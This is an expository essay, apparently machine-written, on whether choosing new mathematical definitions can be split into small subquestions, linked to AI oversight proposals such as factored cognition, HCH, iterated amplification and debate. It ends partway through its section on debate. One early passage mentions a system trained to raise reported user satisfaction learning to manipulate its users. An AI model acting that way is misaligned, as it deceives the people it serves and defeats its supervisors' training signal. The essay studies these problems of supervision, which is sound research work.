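# New definitions and theory-building in mathematics, and whether choosing concepts can be split into subquestions

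## Lemmas, definitions and the idea of splitting thought into subquestions

Theory-building in mathematics means choosing definitions and organizing results around them, as distinct from proving statements about objects that are already defined. Much mathematical progress has come from new concepts that turned a problem mathematicians had failed to solve directly into a routine calculation, or into parts that several people could work on.

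How people find such notions is an old question in the history and philosophy of mathematics. It now also bears on AI, because some plans for supervising AI systems rely on the assumption that hard thinking can be split into small questions that workers can answer without ever seeing the whole problem. Proofs seem to support this assumption, because a long proof can be split into smaller statements. Definitions are a harder case. One view is that a single mind has to hold the entire problem to find the right definition. Another is that a large enough tree of small questions would also find it. A third is that communities find definitions by proposing, attacking and repairing them over decades.

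### Theorems, lemmas and definitions

A theorem is a statement that follows by valid steps from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. A lemma is a smaller statement that a mathematician proves on the way to a theorem. Euclid's lemma is typical: if a prime number divides the product of two whole numbers, it divides at least one of them. Mathematicians use it to prove that every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way, apart from the order. Someone writing that proof needs to know what the lemma is but not how Euclid proved it.

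A definition fixes what a word means. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. Nobody can prove or refute a definition, but some definitions are more useful than others. If 1 counted as a prime, Euclid's lemma would still hold, but unique factorization would fail, since 6 would be both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. Every later theorem that relies on unique factorization would need an extra clause about 1. The choice of definition comes before the lemmas and partly determines what they are.

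Lemmas save work because a result proved once can be used many times. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) measured this saving on proofs produced by SAT solvers, which are programs that work out whether a long list of yes-or-no constraints can all hold at once. These proofs normally repeat the same pattern of steps in full wherever the argument needs it. One test problem was to show that ten colours are too few for a 10 × 10 board if any two squares a queen's move apart must differ in colour. A very helpful step is to show that every colour must appear in every row, every column and both long diagonals, 22 lines in all. Deriving this separately for each colour and line takes 427,240 steps, compared with 9,773 using a single lemma that covers all the lines.

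Lemma-level decomposition means dividing a problem into statements that people can prove separately while the definitions stay fixed. It works because the person proving a lemma needs to know only its statement and the definitions.

### Factored cognition, HCH and iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the supervisor's difficulty in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In his example, an AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that its supervisor cannot follow. The supervisor can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it. A supervisor who refuses every such recommendation gives up much of what the system could do.

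In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call a task "beyond human scale" if a single person can neither do it nor judge how well a machine has done it. One of their examples is setting economic policy, where results take years to appear and so provide a very slow training signal. Short-term substitutes can also cause problems. For example, a system trained to raise the satisfaction its users report may learn to manipulate them.

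A supervisor who cannot judge a whole answer might still be able to judge the steps, if they were small enough. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that sophisticated thinking can be done as many small, mostly independent tasks. The best-known illustration comes from *Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on the idea. A person has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. The copies are just as capable and also have fifteen minutes each, but they run so fast that the person gets their answers at once. Each copy can then use 100 copies of its own, and so on. The third level has a million workers, who together put in 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years, though none works for more than fifteen minutes. Each worker has one subquestion and only the information that came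 with it. Ought calls a system process-based if people supervise these reasoning steps, and outcome-based if they supervise only the final result.

Christiano had named the limiting case HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", in 2016. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers each subquestion exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. This produces a tree of copies of one person with no bottom level. Nobody can build such a tree, but Christiano offered it as a precise standard for what a person's considered judgment would be. People disagree about how much it could work out.

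Iterated amplification is a training method that aims at something like HCH with a real model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes its basic form as training a model M to imitate Amp(M), the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to M, and continuing as both improve. In Christiano and colleagues' version, the human writes a subquestion, reads the current model's answer, writes another, and answers the original question after a fixed number of rounds. The model then trains on the original questions paired with the final answers. At first the model's answers are useless and the human does all the work. Once the model has learned to answer easy questions, the human can use its answers to solve slightly harder ones, which the model then learns too. If all goes well, the finished model approximates a very large team of copies of the human.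 It doesn't have to reason like a team, because the tree of subquestions only generates training data, and the model may come to treat a problem as a whole.

The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the model does at least slightly better than a single copy. Christiano and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. The question divides into which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The question of cost divides again into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The example is persuasive for cases like this one, where everyone involved already has the notions of usefulness, cost and risk, but it leaves open what happens when the concepts needed to divide a question do not yet exist.

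The paper says its experiments also leave open whether people can split real tasks into subquestions. Its models learned to solve five toy problems almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. One problem was to work out where an item ends up after k applications of a fixed shuffle of 64 items. This problem can be split because applying a shuffle 2k times is the same as applying it k times and then k times more. But a hand-written program, rather than a person, did the splitting in every case.

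### A new concept on the chessboard

A puzzle that Psychology Today traces to *Critical Thinking*, a 1946 book by the philosopher Max Black, shows what it is like to lack the right headings. Removing two diagonally opposite corner squares from a chessboard leaves 62 squares, which have the same area as 31 dominoes that each cover two adjacent squares. Can the dominoes cover the board?

Trying placements is a poor way to find out whether dominoes can cover the cut board, because a failed attempt rules out one arrangement and gives almost no information about the rest. Every domino covers one light square and one dark one, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no covering exists.

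In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, Asvin G. uses the puzzle to distinguish two meanings of "concept". An implicit concept changes which of the available moves one tries first. Examples are a chess player's sense that a position looks dangerous and the trained intuition of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which ranks legal moves but never adds one. An explicit concept is a named notion that adds moves. For example, counting the squares of each colour is a step that someone who thinks only in domino placements does not have.

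Asvin G.'s other main example is the city of Königsberg, where seven bridges joined four pieces of land and people wondered whether a walk could cross each bridge exactly once. Euler counted the bridges at each piece of land instead of looking at routes. A walker who enters must also leave, so every piece of land except the first and last on the walk needs an even number of bridges. All four had an odd number, so no such walk exists. The count is now called the degree of a vertex, and students of graph theory use it without noticing. Asvin G. describes this as an explicit concept becoming implicit.

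Asvin G. also holds that some problems require an explicit concept, and that no cleverness in trying placements could show the chessboard covering to be impossible. Taken literally, that is too strong, because the 8 × 8 case can be settled without a new concept by a tedious but finite search. In *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*, John McCarthy (1964), one of the founders of AI research, conjectured that the puzzle would be very hard for theorem-proving programs, because the usual counting argument does not translate easily into the logic they worked in. But in *Creative Solutions to Problems*, McCarthy (1999) reported that programs had since solved the ordinary board by systematic search, one of them in 5.3 seconds on a desktop computer of the time.

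The need for new definitions becomes clear on larger boards. Resolution is a basic proof method that combines existing constraints and never introduces new terms. Bryant and colleagues cite a theorem that the length of any resolution proof for an n × n board, in the usual placement language, grows exponentially with n. At n = 20, a modern solver produced a proof of over 65 million clauses. They then let the proof define new variables, which keep a running total of the dominoes that stick out of each column into the next. Each domino counts as 1 or 2 depending on whether its row and column numbers add up to an even or an odd number, which expresses the board's colouring in arithmetic. With these variables, the proofs stay below a million clauses up to n = 140, and with lemmas as well, up to n = 384.

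This is a rare case where the effects of a definition and of lemmas can be seen separately. The new variables eliminated the exponential growth, while the lemmas shortened an already manageable proof by a factor of about nine at n = 1000. An earlier method that exploits the symmetry of the board also avoided the exponential growth, so colouring was not the only approach that could have helped.

A human solver can also prove the result without colouring. McCarthy's lectures on the puzzle set off an informal contest for the least creative proof, and the mathematician Shmuel Winograd entered one that used no colours. The top row has seven squares, and dominoes lying within it cover an even number of them, so an odd number of dominoes must extend into the second row. Similarly, an odd number cross each of the seven boundaries between rows, so the number of vertical dominoes is odd. By the same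 argument, the number of horizontal dominoes is odd. The total must therefore be even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes. McCarthy still judged this proof creative. By his definition, a solution is creative if it uses concepts found neither in the statement of the problem nor in the general knowledge around it, and the parity of the dominoes that cross a line is not part of the puzzle's statement.

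That definition makes novelty relative to what the solver already knows. A chessboard is already coloured, even if most people dismiss the colours as decoration. In a psychological experiment on this puzzle, *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019), chess experts performed better than other participants but had a weaker "Aha!" experience, presumably because the concept was easier for them to think of.

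### Proposing, judging and using a concept

Once someone has defined the colour of a square, the rest of the proof is easy to split among workers who don't need to know about the domino puzzle. The colour is the remainder when the row number plus the column number is divided by 2. One worker checks that two adjacent squares always differ in colour. Another counts the squares of each colour on the cut board. A third shows that if every piece covers one square of each colour and no two pieces overlap, the pieces together cover equal numbers of both colours.

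It is unclear whether short-lived workers could also have produced the definition. The general question is whether many workers, each with a little time and a small part of the context, can find better definitions when the existing ones are not good enough for a problem, without anyone holding the whole problem in mind.

The question covers three tasks that people often confuse. The first is proposing a concept, which in the mutilated chessboard problem means thinking of colour when the problem mentions only squares and dominoes. Experience suggests looking for a quantity that every move leaves unchanged, but as Asvin G. points out, this hint doesn't identify the quantity. The second is using the concept to prove things, and this is where lemma-level decomposition applies. McCarthy gives an example using a proof by Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, that works along the diagonals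 of the board. McCarthy found that someone else could finish the argument after being told in one sentence to start next to a missing corner and compute how many dominoes stick out of each diagonal into the next, though he reports testing this only on "a sample of one veterinarian".

Judging whether a concept deserves adoption is a separate task, because a definition rarely shows its worth by itself. McCarthy remarks that writing down the definition of colour is a creative step but does not yet solve the puzzle; the key step is to see that any set of non-overlapping dominoes covers equal numbers of both colours. On the chessboard, the definition proves useful within a minute, so judging it seems to take little effort. If the two missing squares have different colours, a covering always exists, and one can find it by laying dominoes along a closed path through all the squares. On other boards,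 equal numbers do not guarantee a covering, so colour can only show that a covering is impossible. *Tilings*, a survey of tiling problems, includes a board on which no domino can reach the upper left square, whatever the count. Someone deciding whether to build a theory on colour would want to know about this limit, and would have to look well beyond the original puzzle to find it.

Performance on one of these tasks is weak evidence of performance on the others. Bryant and colleagues' software applies its column totals thousands of times without error, but people chose the totals. Almost anyone who hears the colouring argument sees at once that it is right, including people who have just spent half an hour trying to place the dominoes without thinking of it.

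## The view that finding the right concept takes one mind

The mutilated chessboard is a poor test of whether a new concept has to come from a single mind, because the whole puzzle fits in anyone's head, unlike most research problems. People who doubt that short-lived workers could find new concepts for research problems argue that a mathematician finds a concept by noticing that many facts, often from distant parts of a subject, fit together. In their view, this requires having the facts in mind at the same time, and a worker with fifteen minutes, or even a day, cannot take in that many. They also argue that summaries from earlier workers would not solve this, because nobody knows which facts matter until the concept exists, and a summary leaves out the ones that looked irrelevant.

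Critics of Christiano's proposals made most of the case for this view piecemeal, in online exchanges, and some of them accept only part of it. Nearly all of its claims are empirical. Experimenters could measure how much a person learns in a day and how much of that they can pass on to someone else, and historians can examine how mathematicians came to particular concepts. The hardest claim to test is that one person has to hold all the facts in mind together. Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry in the middle of the twentieth century, valued his capacity for solitude, but a discovery made alone doesn't show that several people couldn't have made it by dividing the work.

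### Facts that have to meet

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis recalls a famous case of distant facts fitting together. The number 196,883 appeared in the study of the Monster, an enormous finite group of symmetries, and 196,884 appeared in the study of modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions used in number theory. John McKay remarked that the two numbers differ by 1. A connection between the subjects seemed so absurd that mathematicians called it moonshine, and Richard Borcherds won a Fields Medal in 1998 for proving that it exists. A short-lived worker could easily have compared the two numbers, which would fit on an index card, but only if someone had sent it both, and there was no obvious reason to do so.

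In *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, Tal Yarkoni imagines a repository of everything anyone could want to know about the brain. No neuroscientist could absorb it all, and Yarkoni expects that researchers would keep investigating questions whose answers it already contained, because they wouldn't recognize that they had the information. The thought experiment makes it plausible that a group can have all the necessary facts without anyone being able to use them, but it leaves open whether a well-organized team could do better by querying the repository piece by piece.

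Some of what a mathematician brings to a problem may be skill that can't be stated as facts. In an argument that Christiano credits to Wei Dai, a person has learned to do a task well, but the method exists only in the wiring of their brain, and they can use it only on the kind of input they learned from. If that input is an entire scientific hypothesis, they can't use the skill once the hypothesis is split into pieces.

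Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist whom Bessis quotes, describes something similar in his own work. Scholze had "some idea" of what he later called diamonds, a kind of geometric object, for a long time before he could really think about them. Finding a good name took several months, perhaps a year, and writing down the correct definition, among many close variants, took another two or three years. At first he had an idea he could not yet communicate, and it is hard to see what he could have put in a note to a successor.

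### Yudkowsky's challenge

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, turned the limit on a worker's time into a specific task. He had asked Christiano what a large aggregate of small workers would look like in practice. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with no one understanding the whole. The limit was a day because the model is trained on examples of people's work, and there would be too few examples if each one took a month.

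Yudkowsky then asked how any number of clever workers could invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks, if each started out knowing only arithmetic and had one day to work. In his example, each worker can understand algebra by the end of the day, but the next one starts from arithmetic again.

The Hessian is a table of how the slope of a network's error with respect to each parameter changes as any parameter changes. For a network with a million parameters, it has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization uses this information to choose better training steps, but it calculates only the table's product with a series of chosen directions, not the table itself.

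Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization, which was already out of date when he wrote, because he wanted an example that no everyday picture conveys. A person can partly understand a second derivative by thinking of acceleration. But he saw no metaphor that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design, and he thought such a person would be very unlikely to invent one.

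Yudkowsky excludes one way for the workers to succeed. People who know only arithmetic can run any computer program by hand if they have enough time and paper, and the program might be intelligent enough to invent the method. He compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following written rules. Even if the whole arrangement understands Chinese, the person inside cannot use it to order the food they like. Similarly, the one-day workers, however well-meaning, could not tell whether the program was using Hessian-free optimization for a good purpose or a bad one, and people were included in the tree so that they could tell.

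The challenge is therefore partly about supervision. A tree of workers might well output the method, but Yudkowsky doubts that it could do so while anyone in it understood enough to steer. The case he excludes still fits the one-mind view of where concepts come from, since the program would be the mind that found the concept and the workers would be its hardware.

The difficulty of the challenge depends heavily on what the workers know at the start of the day. A worker who already knew calculus and linear algebra well could probably follow an explanation of Hessian-free optimization within a day. Yudkowsky could respond by choosing a more advanced concept, and for any fixed lifespan there may always be one whose prerequisites take too long to learn. But mathematicians also make prerequisites quicker to learn. Students now learn the degree of a vertex in minutes, without retracing Euler's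 reasoning about bridges. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how far this shortening can go. Christiano thought that people could learn to split such tasks, and proposed to settle the disagreement by experiment.

### The cost of catching up

Workers who each have only a short time on a problem can leave notes for the next worker, as long as there is time to write and read them. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a chain in which each worker receives the problem, the previous worker's partial answer and the number of workers still to come.

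A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought this condition would fail for the most interesting problems. Some procedures need very little memory. The simplex algorithm, for example, finds the largest value of a quantity under linear constraints by improving one candidate solution step by step. A single table contains everything needed for the next step, so a different worker could carry out each one. Other searches have what the commenter called "wide" state, because the searcher draws on the current position, the places already visited and earlier judgments about where to go. The commenter expected creative science and engineering to have wide state that nobody could easily compress. Each new scientist might then spend a week catching up on everything done so far and vanish before adding anything.

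If a worker lives for a time T and needs a time c to catch up, T − c remains for new work. Hiring a thousand times as many workers multiplies the total time for new work by at most a thousand, which does not help if c is as large as T. The catching-up time may also grow as the project advances, so a chain that begins well can still stop. Progress therefore depends on whether someone can keep c small by rewriting the notes, and a good definition is one of the main ways to do that. This makes the argument less decisive for mathematics than it first appears, although it is unclear who would find the definition while the notes were still long.

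Another comment in the same discussion estimated that a scientist with a week might need a day or two to absorb what decades or centuries of earlier reasoning had established, leaving most of the week for further work. The commenter found it plausible that large teams of such scientists could reproduce any human intellectual progress. Ten million scientists with ten minutes each have about 190 years between them, yet the commenter doubted that they could match one scientist working for a week, unless they became "human transistors" in a computation they didn't understand. These figures are guesses, and the commenter was ready to revise the ten-minute one. The disagreement is about how much time each person needs, since someone can accept the whole catching-up argument and still think that a week is long enough.

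Sharing discoveries is harder in a tree than in a chain, because a worker in a tree reports only to whoever asked the question and has no contact with workers on other branches. This is harmless if the branches are unrelated. But when a discovery on one branch should change the work on another, it has to be passed up the tree and back down, and the person at the junction has to see that it matters. The first commenter gave the example of AlphaGo, which improved its intuition only between games, so that every branch of a search could start with the same copy. A program that refined its intuition during a game would need a way to share the refinement across branches.

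### Reporting to a meeting and leaving

*Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, by Steve Byrnes, uses a team meeting to illustrate what factored cognition loses. In an ordinary meeting, a person might sit quietly until a colleague suggests an idea that the person happened to try last week without success, and then speak up. In factored cognition, Byrnes argues, people come to the meeting, present a report and leave, so anything important they would have said later goes unsaid.

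Byrnes thinks a single person's understanding works like the meeting, with a vast number of small pieces of knowledge that stay inactive until something triggers them. The rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac is not quite true, but programmers can rely on it because they also know many of the exceptions. If a file path or a call to a system library comes up, they remember the relevant exception without anyone asking.

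The comparison shows why better summaries would solve only part of the problem. The report's writer would have to foresee that someone was going to suggest last week's failed idea in order to include it. A tree of workers can in principle recover the information, since another worker can always ask whether anybody has tried the idea. But that worker has to think of asking, whereas in the meeting someone who knows about the failure only has to hear the suggestion. This seems especially relevant to new concepts, because nobody can ask how a fact bears on a concept that nobody has thought of yet. Byrnes was only "cautiously pessimistic" and thought the approach worth trying.

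### Wentworth's criticism of problem factorization

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, called HCH an infinite bureaucracy in a post that he labelled an uncharitable rant and not his considered judgment. He wrote that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but bureaucracies still work badly because coordination and good interfaces between people's work are scarce. For example, he expected that a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows contract law would usually write a worse contract together than one person with both kinds of knowledge. An engineer who joined the discussion reported that in teams of ten, everyone had to keep explaining things to everyone else. The engineer added that the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the algorithm, which a person who knew only about lasers would not have thought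 of.

One objection was that much of the trouble in real organizations comes from rival interests, which copies of a single person would not have. Wentworth replied that he had seen many coordination problems in startups of about twenty people who basically wanted the same thing. He also cited Ought's relay experiments, in which people worked on a problem in short shifts and passed on their notes. Neither the startups nor the relays involved copies of one person who had spent years perfecting a way of working together. They are therefore weak evidence about the idealized tree, though better evidence about systems people could build soon.

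Large organizations do things that no individual could. Wentworth replies that a hundred people can do anything one person can do in a month, by letting one of them do it. A group's success is therefore evidence that the work can be split only if no member did a very large share of the thinking. The same caution applies to mathematical theories with many contributors, because one person may still have found the central concept.

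Wentworth accepts that many problems can be split, and mentions production lines and competitive markets as cases where people have done it well. He is concerned about using splitting as a general strategy for aligning AI. Such a scheme has to divide every subproblem, and then the subproblems of those, so it fails if there is even one that people cannot divide without missing a crucial consideration. A less ambitious scheme could give that subproblem to one person for a year. This would work only if the subproblem were small enough for one person to solve, and the original scheme was meant for problems beyond human scale.

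He was "a lot more optimistic" about mathematics than about anything involving the real world. That is reasonable for proofs, because a lemma has an exact statement and anyone can check whether a worker has proved it. Choosing a definition has neither advantage, so his optimism may not extend to it.

### Bessis on his own definitions

Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, is blunt about the difference between finding definitions and proving theorems. He ranks Theorem 0.5 of his unpublished paper on Garside categories as his second-best result. Garside theory grew out of methods for calculating with braids. The theorem's proof takes only a few pages of fairly ordinary group theory. The preliminaries are longer but even easier, mostly rewriting a dozen or so classical papers with slightly more general axioms. Bessis knew as soon as he thought of the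 theorem that it was true and would be straightforward to prove.

The hard part for David Bessis was to sense that there should be "something like Theorem 0.5" and to find a framework in which he could easily express it. He says the real innovation is the language, especially Definitions 2.4 and 9.3. He then used Definition 9.3 to help prove the *K*(*π*,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, a classical problem about the shape of certain spaces associated with them. That proof made his reputation, but he calls the David who wrote it "a social parasite" of the David who found the definitions. Other people could use the language without repeating his search for it, and much of the missing groundwork later appeared in a 700-page book on Garside theory.

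This is one person's recollection, from an essay arguing that mathematicians give theorems too much credit and concepts too little. It is still good evidence that finding the definitions can take most of the effort, and that the remaining work can be routine enough to hand to others. It is weaker evidence that the definitions had to come from one mind, because a team had already reached essentially the same idea that Bessis found alone. While tidying up the idea behind Definition 9.3, which had felt to him like a stroke of genius, he discovered that his "divided Garside categories" were essentially equivalent to a construction in algebraic K-theory, a distant branch of mathematics. Bökstedt, Hsiang and Madsen had found a way there of subdividing an object introduced by Alain Connes.

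Bessis suspects that a good language model might have spotted the resemblance while he still did not know where his work was heading. By his estimate, a typical professional mathematician has read a few hundred papers out of millions, whereas a model can be trained on the entire literature. If he is right, the claim that a short-lived worker cannot hold enough facts is much weaker for models than for people. Each copy of a model would start its fifteen minutes already trained on both Garside theory and K-theory, and would need notes only on what other workers had found since its training ended.

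## The view that choosing concepts can be split into subquestions

Before language models trained on whole literatures existed, Christiano argued that short-lived workers could find new concepts, and his argument doesn't depend on such models. Much of it is in his replies under Eliezer Yudkowsky's post. He thought the workers could match a great mathematician's results without the mathematician's insight, though it would take an enormous amount of work. He thought the amount of work would matter little because nobody would ever run the full tree of subquestions.

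### Doing without insight

Yudkowsky once offered calculus as an example of understanding that cannot be spread over many people. Christiano replied that people can easily share out anything they can formalize, since each of them can hold a few of the formal statements. In his account, intuition only helps people reach quickly what they could reach slowly with the formal rules. For example, three workers can differentiate x² sin x without any of them picturing a slope. The first asks the second for the derivative of x² and the third for the derivative of sin x, then uses the product rule to combine their answers, 2x and cos x, into 2x sin x + x² cos x.

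This is convincing for concepts that already have a formal definition, but someone had to find the rules of calculus before anyone could divide them among subquestions. In the years when Scholze had only "some idea" of diamonds, there were no formal statements to divide.

For cases like that, Christiano relies on search: many workers make proposals and others judge them, replacing one person's stroke of insight. He accepts that this only replaces the problem of finding a good idea with the problem of recognizing one. The judges can put far more work into a proposal than its author did, but in a large search some proposals will look good only because they exploit a weakness in the judging. In mathematics, for instance, if nothing satisfies a definition, every claim about all the objects it defines is true, so judges who reward definitions for making theorems easy to prove would give it top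 marks. Anyone can learn to check for this, but Christiano's argument depends on judging in general staying reliable when it is divided among people who each see very little.

He isn't very worried about how much work the tree requires. A worker who needs something that people on another branch discovered can ask for that whole branch to be run again as a subquestion. This would be extremely wasteful with real people, but in iterated amplification the trained model stands in for everyone further down the tree, so a deeper tree mainly means more rounds of training.

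The model still has to be able to learn the answers the tree would produce. Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, points out that a model can imitate an exponentially large tree only if the same answers can be computed with less work. If finding a certain definition required examining a trillion candidates, training could not teach a small model to find such definitions quickly. If the successful candidates have something in common, the model might learn to recognize it, and would then have something like a mathematician's intuition for definitions. But then a single model would be coming up with the concept, having learned how from the tree's answers.

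Christiano also accepts Wei Dai's point that splitting a task can lose a learned skill, which the workers would then have to relearn from scratch using the original data. He thinks this loss is tolerable if a tree of people who had never practised the task could eventually work out how to do it. Mathematics is a favourable case because relearning it doesn't require a laboratory. But a tree of people who know only arithmetic might have to redo centuries of work, which is close to the task Yudkowsky set in his challenge.

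Christiano conceded that on some problems, 100,000 scientists working one after another for a week each might fail to match one scientist working for a year. These were problems that need unusual creativity or "complex concepts that need to be manipulated intuitively". He didn't think this was true of uploading a human brain to a computer, where he expected the work to consist of comparing approaches, checking constraints and fitting hypotheses to data. Finding a new definition looks more like the first kind of problem.

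### A question tree for the chessboard

The mutilated chessboard is small enough to write out such a tree in full. Suppose the workers know arithmetic and understand what a proof is, but have only seen the board as a plain grid. Each worker sees one question and the answers to any subquestions they ask. Rows and columns run from 1 to 8, and the missing squares are (1, 1) and (8, 8).

| Subquestion | Answer | Routine or insight? |
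|---|---|---|
| 1. Does any arrangement of dominoes work? | Many attempts, no success | Routine |
| 2. How could someone prove that none works? | Lay the dominoes one at a time. Find a feature of the uncovered squares that no domino changes, but that differs between the start and a finished covering | Routine for people who know this type of proof; otherwise a large part of the insight |
| 3. What does every domino leave unchanged? | Depends on 3a to 3d | Easy to ask after question 2, hard to answer |
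| 3a. Does the number of uncovered squares stay even? | Yes, but 62 and 0 are both even, so this proves nothing | Routine |
| 3b. How do the positions of a domino's two squares differ? | By 1 in the row or by 1 in the column, never both | Routine |
| 3c. What number, computed from row and column, changes equally in both directions? | Row plus column, which changes by 1 | The question contains most of the insight |
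| 3d. What does this leave unchanged? | Each domino covers one square with an even sum and one with an odd sum, so the surplus of uncovered odd squares over even ones stays the same | Nearly routine |
| 4. What is that surplus at the start and at the end? | 32 − 30 = 2 at the start, but 0 on a covered board, so no covering exists | Routine |

Christiano proposed replacing insight with search, and this works for question 3c. Five workers could each test one simple expression in the row r and the column c. A step to the right changes r by 0, c by 1, r + c by 1, r − c by −1 and r × c by r. A step down changes them by 1, 0, 1, 1 and c, respectively. Only r + c changes by the same amount in both directions, though r − c would also work, since all that matters is whether the number is odd or even.

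The difficult step is writing 3c, because someone who asks for a number that is the same for both directions has almost described the colouring already. The worker on question 3 has to think of 3c knowing only that counting squares fails and that dominoes can lie in two directions. A practised puzzle-solver might manage it, but many people would not.

A less inspired route starts from the failures. Suppose that many workers each lay 30 dominoes and report the two squares left over. In every report, each square has one odd and one even coordinate. Another worker, told nothing about dominoes and asked only to look for patterns in a list of number pairs, could well notice this. Someone still has to think of recording the leftover squares, but that is an ordinary thing to ask about a failed attempt. This route supports Christiano's view better than the table does, because none of its questions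 comes close to describing the answer.

### The cost of search

A commenter objected that a search needs some ordering of the candidates, so that the workers examine different ones and together cover the whole space. Christiano replied that they could pick at random. If each pick has probability p of being good enough, this takes 1/p picks on average, so the amount of work depends on what counts as a candidate.

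There are 2⁶⁴ ways to paint the 64 squares of a full chessboard in two colours, or about 18 billion billion. Only the usual colouring and its reverse give every domino one square of each colour, so workers painting at random would need about 9 billion billion attempts. If they instead tried the remainder when a × row + b × column is divided by m, with a and b running from 0 to m − 1, they would have only 384 formulas to check for all m from 2 to 10. The usual colouring is one of the four with m = 2, so a handful of workers could find it in minutes. But the list of formulas is short because whoever drew it up already suspected that remainders were important.

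Nobody has a comparable list for a research-level definition. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, nearly all of them meaningless. Christiano suggests sampling from what people would propose, which is far better, but then p depends on what the proposers know. It may be practically zero if they lack the vocabulary needed to write the definition.

The number of proposals needed also depends on whether judges can recognize partial progress. Suppose a concept requires four new notions, each of which would occur to one worker in a thousand. If the judges recognize each notion as useful when it appears, about 4,000 proposals will be enough. If the notions are useful only in combination, it will take about a trillion (1,000⁴). These numbers are invented, but they show why hiring more proposers is a poor substitute for judges who can evaluate half-formed ideas.

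### Ramanujan and the step inside one person

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, used the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan's account of solving a puzzle as an example of thinking that seems impossible to divide. He said it "does not sound very decomposable" (quoted in Harth's *Intuition*). *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* tells the story. A street has houses numbered 1 to n, with n between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right. The puzzle is to find n and x. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, an expression made of fractions nested inside fractions, which solved the problem for streets of every length. He explained that he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

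The puzzle as posed is easy to divide. The condition simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2, so 451 workers could each test one value of n, and one of them would find n = 288 and x = 204. Finding the general solution takes more thought. The same condition can be written as (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1, so (2n + 1)/(2x) is very close to √2. Cutting off the continued fraction for √2 at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Starting with 3/2, every second fraction gives a street. For example, 577/408 gives 288 houses, with x = 204. A worker who knew the theory of such equations could recognize the rewritten condition without knowing about the street.

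Ramanujan did not need a new concept here, because continued fractions were already well known. In Asvin G.'s terms, the story illustrates an implicit concept, a trained sense of which existing tool to try. His notebooks support Shah's objection better, since they contain new objects, such as mock theta functions, that opened up areas of research. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* grants that step-by-step reasoning is enough to check his results, nearly all of which mathematicians have since proved correct, but its author doubts that such reasoning could have produced them.

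The same post gives a reason why a slow tree might not be good enough. To supervise an AI that reasoned like Ramanujan, people would need to understand whatever it had understood. A commenter suggested that they might first have to work out how it reasoned, and that the effort required could grow faster than any polynomial in the effort of the reasoning itself. Supervisors could instead reject every computation they couldn't understand within a fixed multiple of its length, but they would then lose results like Ramanujan's.

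Harth replies to Shah that people say "intuition" when they can't explain a result afterwards, and that it is not a separate way of thinking. Someone who feels that a conjecture is true and finds a proof two minutes later will cite the proof, even though it played no part in the original feeling. Catching a ball also depends on calculations that nobody can observe in themselves, but few people find it mysterious.

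This makes Ramanujan less exceptional, but Harth thinks it is a problem for factored cognition, because all thinking has hidden steps. A person multiplying 12 by 17 may notice thinking of 10 × 17 and 2 × 17, but not how either product comes to mind. Harth calls such steps primitives, since the person cannot divide them. Every worker in HCH relies on primitives to choose subquestions and combine the answers, and these primitives run within a single person however large the tree is. New primitives usually come from long experience, which a worker with fifteen minutes cannot get.

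Harth also has a simple model of why it helps for one person to keep going. Suppose that each answered question increases a person's understanding by a fraction c of what they already have, because people who understand more ask better questions. After t questions, their understanding has grown by a factor of (1 + c)ᵗ. With c = 0.1, the understanding of someone who has time for 50 questions grows by a factor of about 117. Someone who thinks for a century might get through a million questions. Even if each question added only a thousandth as much (c = 0.0001), the factor would be over 10⁴³. The model assumes that understanding compounds smoothly, which isn't how real progress works. But it does capture a real obstacle to delegating the choice of the next question, because whoever chooses needs to know what the earlier answers revealed.

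Iterated amplification partly gets around the shortage of experience, because the model can acquire new primitives over many rounds of training even if no human worker does. But the model learns from answers that people reached with the help of its earlier versions, so somebody still has to reach the first useful answers with the old primitives.

### Debate supplies the decomposition

Debate is a related proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Shah explained to Perry (2019), in *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, that debate and amplification rely on the same kind of enormous tree of considerations. In amplification, a person checks one node against the nodes directly below it, while in debate the judge looks at a single path down the tree.

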